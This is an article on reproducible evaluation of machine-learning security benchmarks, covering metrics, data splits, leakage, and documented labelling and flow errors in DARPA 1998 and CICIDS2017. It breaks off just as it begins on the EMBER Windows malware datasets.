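# Fixed, versioned benchmark datasets for reproducible security evaluation in machine learning

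## Why a security result depends on its split, preprocessing and version

A benchmark in machine-learning security is a dataset with a task, a measure of success and rules for testing, which researchers share so that they can compare results. For example, it might hold 100,000 programs labeled "malicious" or "harmless", and the task might be to predict the labels of programs a model has not seen. Researchers have built benchmarks from network traffic, Windows and Android programs, source code and, more recently, hacking exercises for AI agents. Results on the same data may still not be comparable, because each team decides which items to test on, which to discard and how to turn raw files into numbers, and these decisions can change a score a great deal. Researchers who publish a fixed, versioned benchmark make these decisions once, document them and keep old versions available.

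Two fields need such benchmarks. One uses machine learning as a security tool, to detect malware, network intrusions or vulnerable code. The other studies the security of machine-learning models themselves, including poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data), adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that the model misclassifies them) and privacy attacks, such as working out whether a person's record was in the training data. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025), a review of security research on large language models, divides the papers it reviews in the same way. In the first field, a benchmark represents the attackers that a detector will face. In the second, it must also fix the model under attack and what the attacker can do, because otherwise a reader may mistake an easier target for a stronger attack.

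### One detector, two scores

Suppose two teams test the same malware detector on the same collection of Windows programs. Team A deletes the malicious files that fewer than ten antivirus products flag, because their labels are doubtful. It shuffles the rest, trains on 80 percent, tests on the other 20 percent, and reports that the detector finds 96 percent of malware. Team B keeps the doubtful files, trains on programs from before July, tests on programs from July onwards, and reports 71 percent. The figures are invented, but two papers that name the same dataset could differ like this without either team making a mistake. Team A measured how well the detector finds well-known malware from a period it was trained on, and Team B measured how well it finds malware from the months after its training data.

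Both teams reported recall, the share of malicious items that a detector finds. Recall leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal in security because attacks are rare. A confusion matrix, which counts right and wrong decisions for each class, includes them. Here is one for a test with 100 malicious and 10,000 harmless files:

| | Detector flags the file | Detector passes the file |
|---|---|---|
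| Malicious (100) | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless (10,000) | 100 | 9,900 |

- Recall is 99 / 100, or 99 percent.
- The false positive rate, the share of harmless files that the detector wrongly flags, is 100 / 10,000, or 1 percent.
- Precision, the share of flagged files that really are malicious, is 99 / 199, or about 50 percent.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives about 0.66.

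An analyst who investigates these alarms wastes half the effort, although the detector classifies 99 percent of all files correctly. If a team then balances the test set by keeping only 100 of the harmless files, the detector wrongly flags one of them. Precision rises to 99 percent and F1 to 0.99, even though the detector, its recall and its false positive rate have not changed.

Most detectors output a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC also covers thresholds with far too many false alarms for practical use, so it can hide large differences at the useful ones. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*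 (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) compares VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerable code, with a much simpler linear classifier. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.984 and 0.986. At a false positive rate of 2.9 percent, the network found 81.8 percent of the vulnerable snippets and the linear classifier found 96.3 percent.

### Splits and leakage

A split divides a dataset into training, validation and test parts. The model learns from the training part, its designer uses the validation part to choose settings such as the alarm threshold, and the test part should stay untouched until the end. Team A used a random split, so the next team will draw a different one unless Team A publishes its own. A fixed split is a published list of which item belongs to which part, so that everyone uses the same split. Team B used a split by date, in which every test item is newer than every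 training item. A grouped split keeps related items, such as variants of one program, in the same part. A benchmark can combine these properties, for instance by publishing a fixed split that also separates older training items from newer test items.

Grouping matters because malware authors reuse their work, so a random shuffle puts variants of the same malware in both the training and test data. Near-duplicates are items so similar that having one in the training data and another in the test data inflates the score. Suppose a test set has 1,000 malicious files, 600 of which have a near-duplicate in the training data. If a detector finds 99 percent of those 600 (594 files) and 70 percent of the other 400 (280 files), its recall is 87.4 percent. With a grouped split, no test file would have a near-duplicate in the training data, and the same detector's recall would be about 70 percent. In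 general, if a share *d* of the test items have near-duplicates in training, and the detector finds a share *a* of those and a share *b* of the others, its recall is *da* + (1 − *d*)*b*. A team that does not know *d* cannot tell how much of its detector's recall comes from memorization.

Near-duplicates are one form of leakage, in which information about the test items reaches the model or its designer before the test. Arp and colleagues use the term "data snooping" and describe three groups of cases. Test snooping is any use of the test part before the final run. It can be easy to overlook, for example when a team calculates how common each word is across the whole dataset and only then splits it. Temporal snooping ignores the order of events, so that a model trains on malware that appeared after the files it has to judge. This inflates the model's score because of drift, the change over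 time in attacks or normal behaviour that makes older training data less useful. Selective snooping means cleaning the data with knowledge that nobody would have in practice. Team A's antivirus filter is one of their examples, because a detector on a real computer has to judge unclear cases as well as clear ones.

Leakage raises a score more when more of the test set leaks. Evertz and colleagues fine-tuned language models to detect vulnerable code and found that the gain in F1 grew almost in proportion to the amount of test data leaked into fine-tuning. With 20 percent leaked, F1 rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. Language models can also have contamination, a form of leakage that a careful split cannot prevent. Their developers train them on large parts of the public internet, which may include the test items or their answers. Of the 72 papers in the review, 47 had leakage or probably had it. The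 reviewers rated leakage as only "likely" in 27 of those 47, a label they used when, for example, the test data had been online before the model's training cutoff.

### Preprocessing and versions

Preprocessing is every step between the raw data and the model's input, including filtering, labelling and extracting features, which are measured properties such as file size. *Using Deep Learning to Solve Computer Security Challenges* (Choi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the logs of a distributed file system. The raw data are lines of text with times, network addresses and error messages. A program replaces each line with a number from 1 to 29 for its type of event, so four long lines become "22, 5, 5, 7". A model trained on this input has no access to the addresses or times. Another team might keep them, which would give its model a different task with the same logs.

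Preprocessing can even remove the information needed to determine a label. VulDeePecker cut each code snippet to 50 tokens (words or symbols) and replaced numbers with generic names. A buffer overflow, a common vulnerability, occurs when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Arp and colleagues found that some of the processed snippets no longer showed how large the block was or how much data went into it, so nobody could work out from them whether the code was vulnerable, although they were still labeled "vulnerable" or not.

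A dataset's name is not enough to identify what a team tested. A version is a named, unchanging state of a benchmark's data, code and rules. If the maintainers correct some labels, they issue a new version and leave the old one in place. A manifest lists every item in a release with its identifier, label, split and checksum. A checksum is a short value computed from a file that changes if the file changes. A second team can use the manifest to confirm, before training, that it has the same files in the same splits. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) includes the exact split, or a script that regenerates it, in the minimum that a new study should release.

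Few studies have met that standard. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, examined 744 machine-learning papers from the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only 298 came with code, and only 22 percent of those code releases split the data into the same training and test sets on every run. One paper cited a dataset without specifying which of its several versions it used. Another released its raw data but not the preprocessing script or the split.

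A security result can also depend on the version of the model under test. Evertz and colleagues re-ran a hate-speech detector whose original paper identified its language model only as "GPT-4". They tested three dated releases from the GPT-4 line on the same tweets and got recall of 82, 41 and 62 percent.

### Repeating a result and finding it again

Fixing the data, code and version makes a result repeatable, but repeating a result is different from confirming it. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies of the same question that each use their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, used the two terms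 the other way round until 2020. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped them and added version numbers to the badges so that readers could tell which definition applied.

Olszewski, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that a result can have either property without the other. Reproduction fails when the original materials disappear or stop working. Olszewski and colleagues could not get 56 percent of the 298 code releases to run, and only 20 percent ran and gave results within 5 percent of the published ones. *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025), from FICS, a security institute at the University of Florida, describes an award-winning study of website cookies in which 14.9 percent of the original web addresses no longer worked when researchers tried to reproduce it.

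A replication can fail because the dataset has changed, even if the method still works. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six security studies of code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, on a newer version of the site's data. Four gave significantly different results that no longer supported the original conclusions. The original findings may well have been right for the older data.

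Reproducing a result also does not guard against a bad design. Anyone who re-runs a test with a leaky split gets the same leak and the same high score. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) note in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* that conference reviewers who check papers by re-running their code often miss such flaws. To find them, someone has to read how the authors built the experiment.

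### Ten pitfalls in thirty papers

Arp and colleagues did this for 30 papers from the previous ten years of the same four conferences, on subjects from malware to online scams. Six researchers reviewed the papers. Two read each paper independently, then discussed it in front of a third, who could settle disputes. The reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. They refined their criteria twice, and each time they re-evaluated every finished review. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where values above 0.8 count as reliable. The study received a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2022 USENIX Security Symposium.

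They looked for ten pitfalls. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, a shorter version of the study, give the share of papers in which each was fully present:

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Fully present |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
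| Data snooping | The model trains with information unavailable in practice | 57% |
| Spurious correlations | The model uses accidental signs that separate the classes | 20% |
| Biased parameter selection | Settings depend on the test set | 10% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The paper lacks a fair comparison with other methods | 20% |
| Inappropriate measures | The score ignores rare attacks or the cost of false alarms | 33% |
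| Base rate fallacy | The reading of the score ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |
| Lab-only evaluation | The authors test only in a laboratory and do not discuss the limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The authors ignore attacks on the model itself | 17% |

The two most common pitfalls concern data and splits. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90 percent of the papers and data snooping in 73 percent. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls, and only 22 percent of the instances were acknowledged in the text. In some papers, the reviewers could not rule out snooping because the text did not describe how the data was split or normalised.

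The reviewers chose the 30 papers as representative rather than at random, so the percentages are a rough guide to the field. They decided doubtful cases in the authors' favour, which probably makes the counts too low. They also surveyed the papers' authors, and 49 of 135 replied. All 49 agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one pitfall, and 44 percent neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid.

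The team also ran experiments to measure how much these flaws distort results. In one, an Android malware detector had partly learned to tell app stores apart. In another, they tested two systems that identify programmers from source code, using 1,632 files from 204 entrants in a programming contest. Many entrants pasted their own template into every file, whether or not they needed it. When the team removed unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48 percent. When they also retrained the systems on cleaned files, accuracy was 6 and 7 percent below the original scores. Most of the 48 percent drop therefore came from the original systems' reliance on the templates, rather than from a lack of other clues to style.

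### Frozen data and small experiments

A fixed benchmark does not solve all of these problems, and it makes one worse because its data become outdated. Researchers can compare a detector from 2018 with one from 2026 only if the test has stayed the same, but attackers will have changed their methods in between. Researchers also become familiar with the test set. Arp and colleagues list "aging datasets" as a kind of snooping, because a designer who has read years of papers about a dataset knows what works on it without opening the test files. They advise adding experiments on recent data, which give a better idea of current performance but have no older results for comparison.

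Many teams can repeat a small experiment, but it may be too small or too artificial for the question. A test with 1,000 harmless files can hardly distinguish a false positive rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.2 percent, since the expected difference is a single file. One dataset that Arp and colleagues examined holds 119 minutes of traffic from a network of three PCs and nine smart devices, on which a program called Mirai spreads. Its creators used it to test Kitsune, an intrusion detector that feeds 115 features of each packet into a set of neural networks. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, Kitsune found 88.2 percent of the malicious packets. A simple rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows found 99.6 percent, because the attack caused an obvious jump in traffic. Arp and colleagues note that such an attack would probably be a tiny part of the traffic in a real network.

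Larger experiments can come closer to real conditions, but fewer people can check them. Olszewski and colleagues' study took about eight person-years and more than 10,000 hours of computing. Some of the models would have needed months of training, but the team had to stop at ten hours.

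## Network intrusion data: DARPA 1998 and CICIDS2017

A network intrusion detector examines network traffic and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Researchers have shared recordings for testing such detectors since 1998, when DARPA, the US defense research agency, sponsored a collection of normal traffic mixed with attacks. A widely used successor is CICIDS2017, which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded over five days in July 2017. Anyone can download the recorded traffic, but researchers using the same collection have often tested on different data, mostly because they processed the traffic differently before giving it to the detector.

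### From packets to labeled flows

Computers on a network exchange packets, small blocks of data that carry the sender's and receiver's addresses. A capture program saves a copy of every passing packet in a file, usually in PCAP format. One packet seldom reveals an attack, so most researchers group packets into flows, each roughly one conversation between two programs. Under a common rule, packets belong to the same flow if they share five values: the two addresses, the two port numbers (which identify the program at each end) and the transport protocol. A program called a flow exporter groups the packets and computes features such as each flow's duration, number of packets and average packet size. Someone then labels each flow as benign or as a particular attack.

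A flow exporter can put requests and replies in one flow or two, and it can end a flow at a closing signal, after a period of silence or after a fixed time. Suppose an attacker spends 200 seconds guessing passwords over a single connection. An exporter that combines both directions and waits for the connection to close records one attack flow. If it cuts flows after 120 seconds, it records two, and if it also separates the directions, it records four. Missing this attack therefore counts as one, two or four errors, depending on exporter settings that many papers do not report.

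In *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis*, Holland, Mittal and colleagues (2022) found 25 terms for the unit of traffic in 50 papers, including "flow", "stream", "session" and "trace". Even papers that used the same term could define it differently. They also cite Draper-Gil and colleagues, who trained models to recognise applications and found that accuracy varied by up to 3 percent across four time limits for a flow.

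The choice of features is not standardized either. In *Network Intrusion Datasets*, Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) surveyed 89 public datasets and found that some provide 10 to 15 features per flow and others more than 100, and that many have no official split.

Labeling is the hardest part of building these datasets, because a flow's features seldom show what its sender intended. In a test network, researchers know when they launched each attack and from which machine, so they can label flows by time and address. This is quick, but it marks everything the attacking machine sent to its target in that period as an attack, including failed connections.

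### Three sets of counts for DARPA 1998

The DARPA 1998 dataset has a fixed split of seven weeks of training traffic and two weeks of test traffic, with 38 kinds of attack in four broad classes. The traffic comes in 45 PCAP files, one per day, and the labels are in separate "list" files. Each line of a list file gives a session's date, start time, two addresses, two ports and label. To use the dataset, a team has to write a program that finds the packets for each line.

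Holland and colleagues counted the sessions in the list files and compared them with the counts in two later papers:

| Class | DARPA list files | Khan and colleagues (2007) | Wang and colleagues (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 1,157,873 | 878,318 | 1,309,598 |
| Denial of service (overloading a machine) | 1,919,937 | 308,808 | 2,152,850 |
| Probing (searching for weaknesses) | 54,793 | 15,120 | 89,301 |
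| Remote to local (an outsider gains access) | 949 | 3,327 | 14,535 |
| User to root (a user gains full control) | 48 | 39 | 436 |

These differences are large enough to affect how a score should be interpreted. Normal traffic makes up 73 percent of Khan and colleagues' data but only 37 percent of the sessions in the list files. A detector that labeled everything normal would be 73 percent accurate on the first and 37 percent on the second. Wang and colleagues' data contained fifteen times as many remote-to-local attacks as the list files, so their detector had far more examples of this rare class to learn from.

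Some of the discrepancy arises because labels are hard to match to packets. Wang and colleagues reported duplicate records and wrong labels in the list files, including a session dated "07/32/1998". Another team could reasonably have repaired or discarded these records differently. Holland and colleagues stress that the papers they compared were better than most, because those papers reported enough detail for a comparison.

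Papers that used CICIDS2017 also worked from different versions of the data, even though its creators published a table of finished, labelled flows along with the raw packets. Holland and colleagues compared the original class counts with those in five later papers and found that no two of the six sets matched. The original has about 2.27 million benign flows, while the five papers used between 80,000 and 454,396. Some teams merged several denial-of-service attacks into one class, and others left out whole classes. One team reprocessed the raw packets with software that treats the two directions of a conversation as separate flows, although the dataset's creators had combined them.

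### KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD

Many researchers avoided the work of matching labels to packets by using KDD Cup 99, a table of ready-made features derived from the DARPA recordings. It covers more than twenty attacks and contains many redundant records, which distort training and testing. Tavallaee and colleagues released NSL-KDD in 2009 to correct some of these faults. It was the most cited of the 13 datasets that Holland and colleagues compared, with 3,339 citations.

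A ready-made table gives everyone the same input, which solves part of the problem, but nobody can compute a new feature from it or check a doubtful label against the packets. Holland and colleagues argue that research on such tables becomes a competition between models on a fixed set of features. The origin of the data is also unclear. Holland and colleagues trace KDD Cup 99 to the DARPA recordings of 1998 and 1999, whereas Flood, Engelen and colleagues, in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (2024), name only those of 1999.

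### pcapML: labels inside the recording

Holland and colleagues' remedy is pcapML, an open-source program that stores labels in the capture file itself. It uses PCAPNG, a newer version of the PCAP format that allows a comment on each packet. The dataset's creator supplies a list of rules, such as "all packets between these two machines from 10:00 to 10:20 are a port scan". pcapML gives each group of matching packets a sample number and writes that number and the label in each packet's comment, and common tools can still open the file.

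The sample numbers make clear what counts as one item. They also let a team publish a fixed split as a list of numbers, which another team can apply without rebuilding the flows. The extra comments increased the size of eight public datasets by 5 to 30 percent. pcapML cannot check whether a label is right, so a mistake in the creator's rules would reach every user in the same form, though this would make the mistake easier to find and correct.

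Holland and colleagues also set up a public leaderboard, which launched with seven datasets. There is little sign that pcapML became a common format. Three years later, Goldschmidt and Chudá still listed the lack of standard repositories among the main reasons researchers overlook existing datasets, and reported that the field had not agreed on a set of features. The later corrections of CICIDS2017 consisted of new flow tables and flow exporters.

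### Errors in CICIDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created CICIDS2017 to address the faults of earlier datasets, according to the dataset's official page, *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*. The Institute had examined eleven datasets published since 1998 and judged most of them out of date and unreliable. Its researchers built a test network with separate groups of attacking and victim machines, and used software agents to imitate the normal activity of 25 users. The attacks included password guessing, denial of service, port scans, attacks on web pages and a botnet (a group of infected machines that take orders from an attacker). The Institute's CICFlowMeter tool converted the packets into about 2.8 million flows, each with about 80 features.

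Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) checked this process step by step in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, reading both the exporter's source code and the packets. They chose CICIDS2017 partly because its creators had documented it well enough for such a check.

The most widespread error was that CICFlowMeter ended TCP flows too early. Under TCP, the protocol behind most web and email traffic, a machine sends a packet marked FIN when it has no more data to send. The other machine may still be sending, so the connection closes only after both have sent a FIN. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN and treated the remaining packets, usually one acknowledgment and the second FIN, as a new flow with the same label as the original. These fragments made up 25.9 percent of all flows and about half of the flows in several attack classes. CICFlowMeter also ignored RST packets,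 which a machine sends to end a connection immediately.

Some fragments also reversed the recorded direction of the next flow, so the victim appeared to have contacted the attacker. Because the Institute labelled flows by source address, destination address and time, some attack flows were labelled benign. The published attack times were imprecise, and Engelen and colleagues had to adjust them before they could reproduce the labels.

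Many flows labeled as attacks contained no attack. Most flows in two classes of web attack carried no data from the attacker. The botnet's controller rejected two-thirds of the connection attempts from infected machines. After a denial-of-service attack brought down a web server, further connections failed but still received the attack label.

One attack tool, DoS Hulk, did not work as intended. It should keep each connection to a web server open for about two minutes to exhaust the server's capacity, but the outdated copy used in this experiment sent requests to close each connection. Better labels cannot fix this because the recording does not contain the named attack. Someone would have to run a working tool and record new traffic.

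### The same accuracy for three versions

To measure the effect of these errors, Engelen and colleagues built three versions of the dataset. For Original, they ran the old exporter and matched the published labels as closely as they could. Intermediate corrects how connections end. Final also gives a separate "Attempted" label to attack flows in which the attacker sent no data, except for port scans, which do not need to send any. On each version they trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, using 75 percent of the flows for training and 25 percent for testing. The table gives the number of flows and the F1 score for a selection of classes:

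| Class | Flows: Original | Flows: Intermediate | Flows: Final | F1: Original | F1: Intermediate | F1: Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2,271,326 | 1,823,964 | 1,823,964 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DoS Hulk | 230,124 | 159,048 | 158,469 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Bot | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Web brute force (password guessing) | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
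| Cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page) | 652 | 679 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 in all three versions because the affected classes are too small to change the rounded figure. In Original, a quarter of the data is about 707,000 flows, of which only about 490 belong to Bot. The detector found 45 percent of those and missed about 270. Finding them all would have raised overall accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. The weighted average of the F1 scores was also 0.99 in each version, since it weights each class by its size.

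The score for Bot fell when the team removed an error because the detector had learned to recognise fragments. Their features differed between attack tools for reasons unrelated to the attacks, such as the length of packet headers, so fragments were easier to classify than real conversations. A researcher who judged the correction by its effect on the score might have rejected it.

Some of the rise from 0.53 to 0.99 comes from a change in which flows counted as attacks. About two thirds of the Bot flows in Intermediate were relabelled "Attempted" in Final, and Engelen and colleagues counted these as benign in the test. A detector that ignored a rejected connection was therefore marked wrong on Intermediate but right on Final.

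Engelen and colleagues had a good reason for this choice. Their detector examines each flow separately, and nobody could tell from one empty connection whether it belongs to an attack. But a security team might well want an alarm when a computer repeatedly tries to reach a botnet's controller, because it means that the computer is infected. Counting the attempts as benign would then give a detector a better score for missing them. The separate label lets users decide how to count these flows, which is better than deleting them, as long as each paper reports the decision.

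The correction appears to contain an error. Its table lists 447,362 attempted flows, but the attack classes lose only 9,103 flows between Intermediate and Final. The larger figure equals the number of benign flows that disappeared in the previous step. The class counts still look sound, but anyone who relied on the table's attempted-flow count would overestimate the number of failed attacks almost fiftyfold.

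### Competing corrections

Other teams soon found more errors. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, reported many new faults in the attacks, features, documentation and labels of CICIDS2017 and its larger successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They also reconstructed and corrected the labelling rules, published them for the first time, and recommended that all dataset creators release theirs. Lanvin and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances it makes*, found packets in the wrong order, duplicate packets and attacks without a correct label.

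The missing labels were not a minor matter. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, compared five versions of the dataset. These were the original, Engelen and colleagues' version (WTMC-2021), Lanvin and colleagues' version (CRiSIS-2022) and two of their own, which they made with a different exporter called NFStream. Lanvin and colleagues had identified about 64,000 port scan flows from Thursday that both the original and WTMC-2021 count as benign:

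| Version | Web brute force | Bot | Thursday port scans | All Thursday attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CICIDS2017 | 1,507 | 1,966 | 0 | 2,216 |
| WTMC-2021 | 151 | 738 | 0 | 222 |
| CRiSIS-2022 | 151 | 738 | 64,185 | 64,407 |
| NFS-2023-nTE | 151 | 738 | 63,957 | 64,174 |
| NFS-2023-TE | 151 | 738 | 71,262 | 71,480 |

Results reported for "the Thursday data" could therefore cover 222 attacks or more than 71,000. The missing labels also inflate the measured false positive rate of a good detector. WTMC-2021 has about 360,000 benign flows for that day, so a detector that correctly flagged all 64,000 scans would appear to have a false positive rate of about 18 percent.

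Pekar and Jozsa disagree with part of Engelen and colleagues' correction. They accept that a TCP connection ends only after both machines have sent a FIN, but point out that commercial flow exporters commonly end a flow at the first FIN or RST. A detector trained on the corrected flows would therefore receive unfamiliar input when used with such equipment. They also found that the repaired CICFlowMeter could keep adding packets to a flow after it should have closed, which left some flows with more than 100 FIN or RST flags. They therefore released one version that ends flows at the first FIN or RST (NFS-2023-TE) and one that does not (NFS-2023-nTE). Which is better depends on whether a researcher wants to follow the protocol or imitate the equipment in use.

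Pekar and Jozsa then trained random forests on all five versions and got high scores on each, so they could not confirm the large improvements reported for earlier corrections. In one exception, with all attacks in a single class, the detector found 77 percent of Tuesday's attacks in the original data and more than 99 percent in every other version. When it had to name the type of attack, every overall score was above 0.98. Recall equals accuracy in all of those results, as happens when classes are weighted by size, so the scores would hide a failure on a small class, as Engelen and colleagues' totals did. Pekar and Jozsa warn that a high score can mask flaws in the data.

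Two more groups rebuilt the flows with other exporters. Rosay and colleagues describe their version, LYCOS-IDS2017, in *Network Intrusion Detection* (2022) and report better results for every algorithm they tried. Pinto, Vitorino and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems*, processed three of the five days with HERA. They could match only ten of HERA's features to CICFlowMeter's, and their models also did better on the new version. A new exporter changes the test flows as well as the training flows, so the higher scores in both comparisons could come from more accurate features or from an easier test.

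### An audit of seven datasets

These corrections dealt with errors in labels and flows. Flood and colleagues investigated whether the traffic was varied enough to test a detector. They examined over 65 classes of attack in seven datasets from 2012 to 2021, including CICIDS2017. For each class, they grouped flows with similar amounts of data and the same destination port, picked an example from each group and found it in the raw packets. They then identified the flow and checked whether its label was right and whether the attack had succeeded.

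They found six recurring faults, which they call "bad smells" after a programmers' term for signs of poor design. Two concern labels, which can be wrong or too vague to show what a class contains. The other four are repetitive attacks, features that accidentally reveal the label, failed attacks that left almost identical traces, and network glitches that make simple traffic look varied. All seven datasets had serious problems. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, for example, the attackers tried to guess passwords for a file-transfer service on a closed port, so no guess could have succeeded.

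Repetition is easy to miss in a large dataset. Every denial-of-service attack in CICIDS2017 targeted the same web page. As a result, 97 percent of the server's replies in those flows had a total size within 1 percent of 11,595 bytes, and no benign flow had that size. Flood and colleagues used this to re-examine LUCID, a neural network that detects denial of service from ten features for each of up to ten packets. They replaced it with a random forest that used only two measures of size and the flow's duration. Both models had an accuracy of 0.997. LUCID may still be better on varied traffic, but researchers cannot test that with this dataset.

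They also re-tested CADE, a system designed to detect attacks that differ from everything in its training data. Its creators had tested it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and included the time of each flow as a feature. Each attack in that dataset took place within a short period, so the time alone could reveal it. Without the time, F1 for an unseen network infiltration attack fell from 0.9999 to 0.0537, but on a corrected version of the dataset it was 0.9964 even without the time. For unseen password guessing, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.12 without the time, and to zero on the corrected data. The conclusion about CADE could therefore change with one feature, the version of the dataset or the choice of attack.

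Flood and colleagues then reviewed 38 papers that had used these datasets. In all but a few, they found no evidence that the authors had looked at the raw packets. Only a minority of the papers used a corrected version, although many predated the corrections. The reviewers often had to infer the authors' assumptions from the papers' methods, and a second reviewer repeated the assessment for only a quarter of the papers, so the exact counts are less certain than the experimental results.

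As a remedy, they recommend testing on attacks of a different class or from a different dataset than those used in training. To show how to add variety to existing data, they also recorded a denial-of-service attack under 60 combinations of network speed and web page size, and added the recordings to CICIDS2017. By their measure, these flows were much more varied than the dataset's roughly 231,000 DoS Hulk flows. A small experiment like this may be more useful for testing whether a detector generalises than a much larger number of near-duplicates.

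### Cleaning the corrected data again

Users of a corrected version must still decide how to label some flows and which data to remove. In November 2026, Zaro's *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* compared four detectors on Liu and colleagues' version. Zaro relabeled the "Attempted" flows as benign, as the dataset's authors advised, whereas Pekar and Jozsa had left them out when they used WTMC-2021. Zaro also removed addresses, ports and times, and discarded flows with missing or infinite values, which left 2,099,971 flows.

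The next step removed a further 384,774 flows, or 18 percent. All but 28 were exact duplicates of another flow with the same features and label, and those 28 had the same features as a flow with a different label. Only 7,695 port scan flows remained, compared with about 224,000 in CRiSIS-2022. Thousands of separate scans can look identical once their addresses, ports and times are removed, so the deleted flows were not necessarily recording errors. But copies in both the training and test data would inflate a detector's score. A grouped split, which keeps all copies of a flow in the same set, would avoid this without deleting anything and would preserve the high proportion of scans that a real network might see. Deleting the copies gives each distinct pattern equal weight. If a benchmark fixed one of these options, its users would not have to choose between them.

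Zaro also compared a random split with a split by date. With a random 70–30 split and the alarm threshold set for a 1 percent false positive rate, all four detectors found more than 99.9 percent of attacks. With a split by date that used the first 70 percent of each type of traffic for training, a small neural network's detection rate fell to 96.2 percent and its false positive rate rose to 1.6 percent. The two detectors based on decision trees still found more than 99 percent of attacks. The split by date could not show much drift, because the recording covers only five days and the earlier and later parts of an attack are often much alike.

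Removing an entire type of attack from the training data had a far greater effect. On average, the random forest detected 76.2 percent of attacks of the missing type, and the other three detectors found 40.2, 25.8 and 22.8 percent. This supports Flood and colleagues' advice to test on other classes of attack. Even after correction and cleaning, a near-perfect score on a random split of CICIDS2017 gives little indication of how well a detector will handle new types of attack.

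### Replacing the old version or keeping both

At least seven versions of the same five days of traffic are in use or available, and none is clearly the standard. There is a case for withdrawing the original, because someone who downloads it without knowing about the corrections will train a detector on fragments and wrong labels and will not be able to tell from the overall accuracy. Flood and colleagues also point out that when researchers each fix the errors they notice, they end up with different benchmarks.

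Withdrawing the original dataset would do more harm, however. Researchers need it to reproduce earlier results and to find out which of them depended on its errors. The corrected versions also differ on when a flow ends and what counts as an attack, so replacing the original would mean choosing one set of definitions while they are still disputed. Fair comparison also requires fixed data, as Goldschmidt and Chudá note. It is better to keep every version under its own name, with a warning on the original, a list of known errors and a recommendation for new work. Version numbers assigned by a clear rule could also show whether a change affects scores.

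Keeping both versions is most useful if someone runs the same detectors on each. Engelen and colleagues did this with their random forest, which let them separate the effect of the fragments from that of the failed attacks. A paper that introduces a new detector could report results on the recommended version and, for comparison with older work, on the original. Papers should also give results for each class, since the overall results barely change between versions.

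A corrected version also needs a new split. When an exporter joins a fragment to its conversation, two items become one, and a published list of test flows no longer matches the data. A split defined by packets or time periods would still work after such a change, which is a practical advantage of pcapML's approach, even if few people use it. The exporter needs a version number too, as do the programs that extract features from files in malware benchmarks, because the resulting data can depend heavily on them. Liu and colleagues' repository, *CNS2022 Code*, gives instructions for rebuilding the corrected data. Users first delete one file from the 2018 recording, because it contains traffic from the previous day, then repair the capture files, put the packets in order and run a modified CICFlowMeter.

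All of these corrections were possible because the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity had published the raw packets. NSL-KDD contains only the finished table of features, so researchers who find an error in them cannot recompute them from the dataset itself.

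## Windows malware: the three EMBER releases

Unlike the creators of CICIDS2017, researchers who build malware benchmarks can seldom publish their raw data. EMBER, a series of benchmarks for detecting malicious Windows programs, provides features, or measured properties, of each program but not the program itself. More than 700 papers had cited the original by September 2025, according to *EMBER2024* (2025), a post by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped build the newest edition. The three editions, EMBER2017, EMBER2018 and EMBER2024, all come with a split by date. They differ in how their creators chose the files and which software computed the features, and both differences limit which results researchers can compare.

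### Features and checksums instead of files

EMBER tests static detection, which means classifying a program as malicious or benign without running it. Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with headers that describe it, such as the type of processor it needs, followed by sections of code and data.

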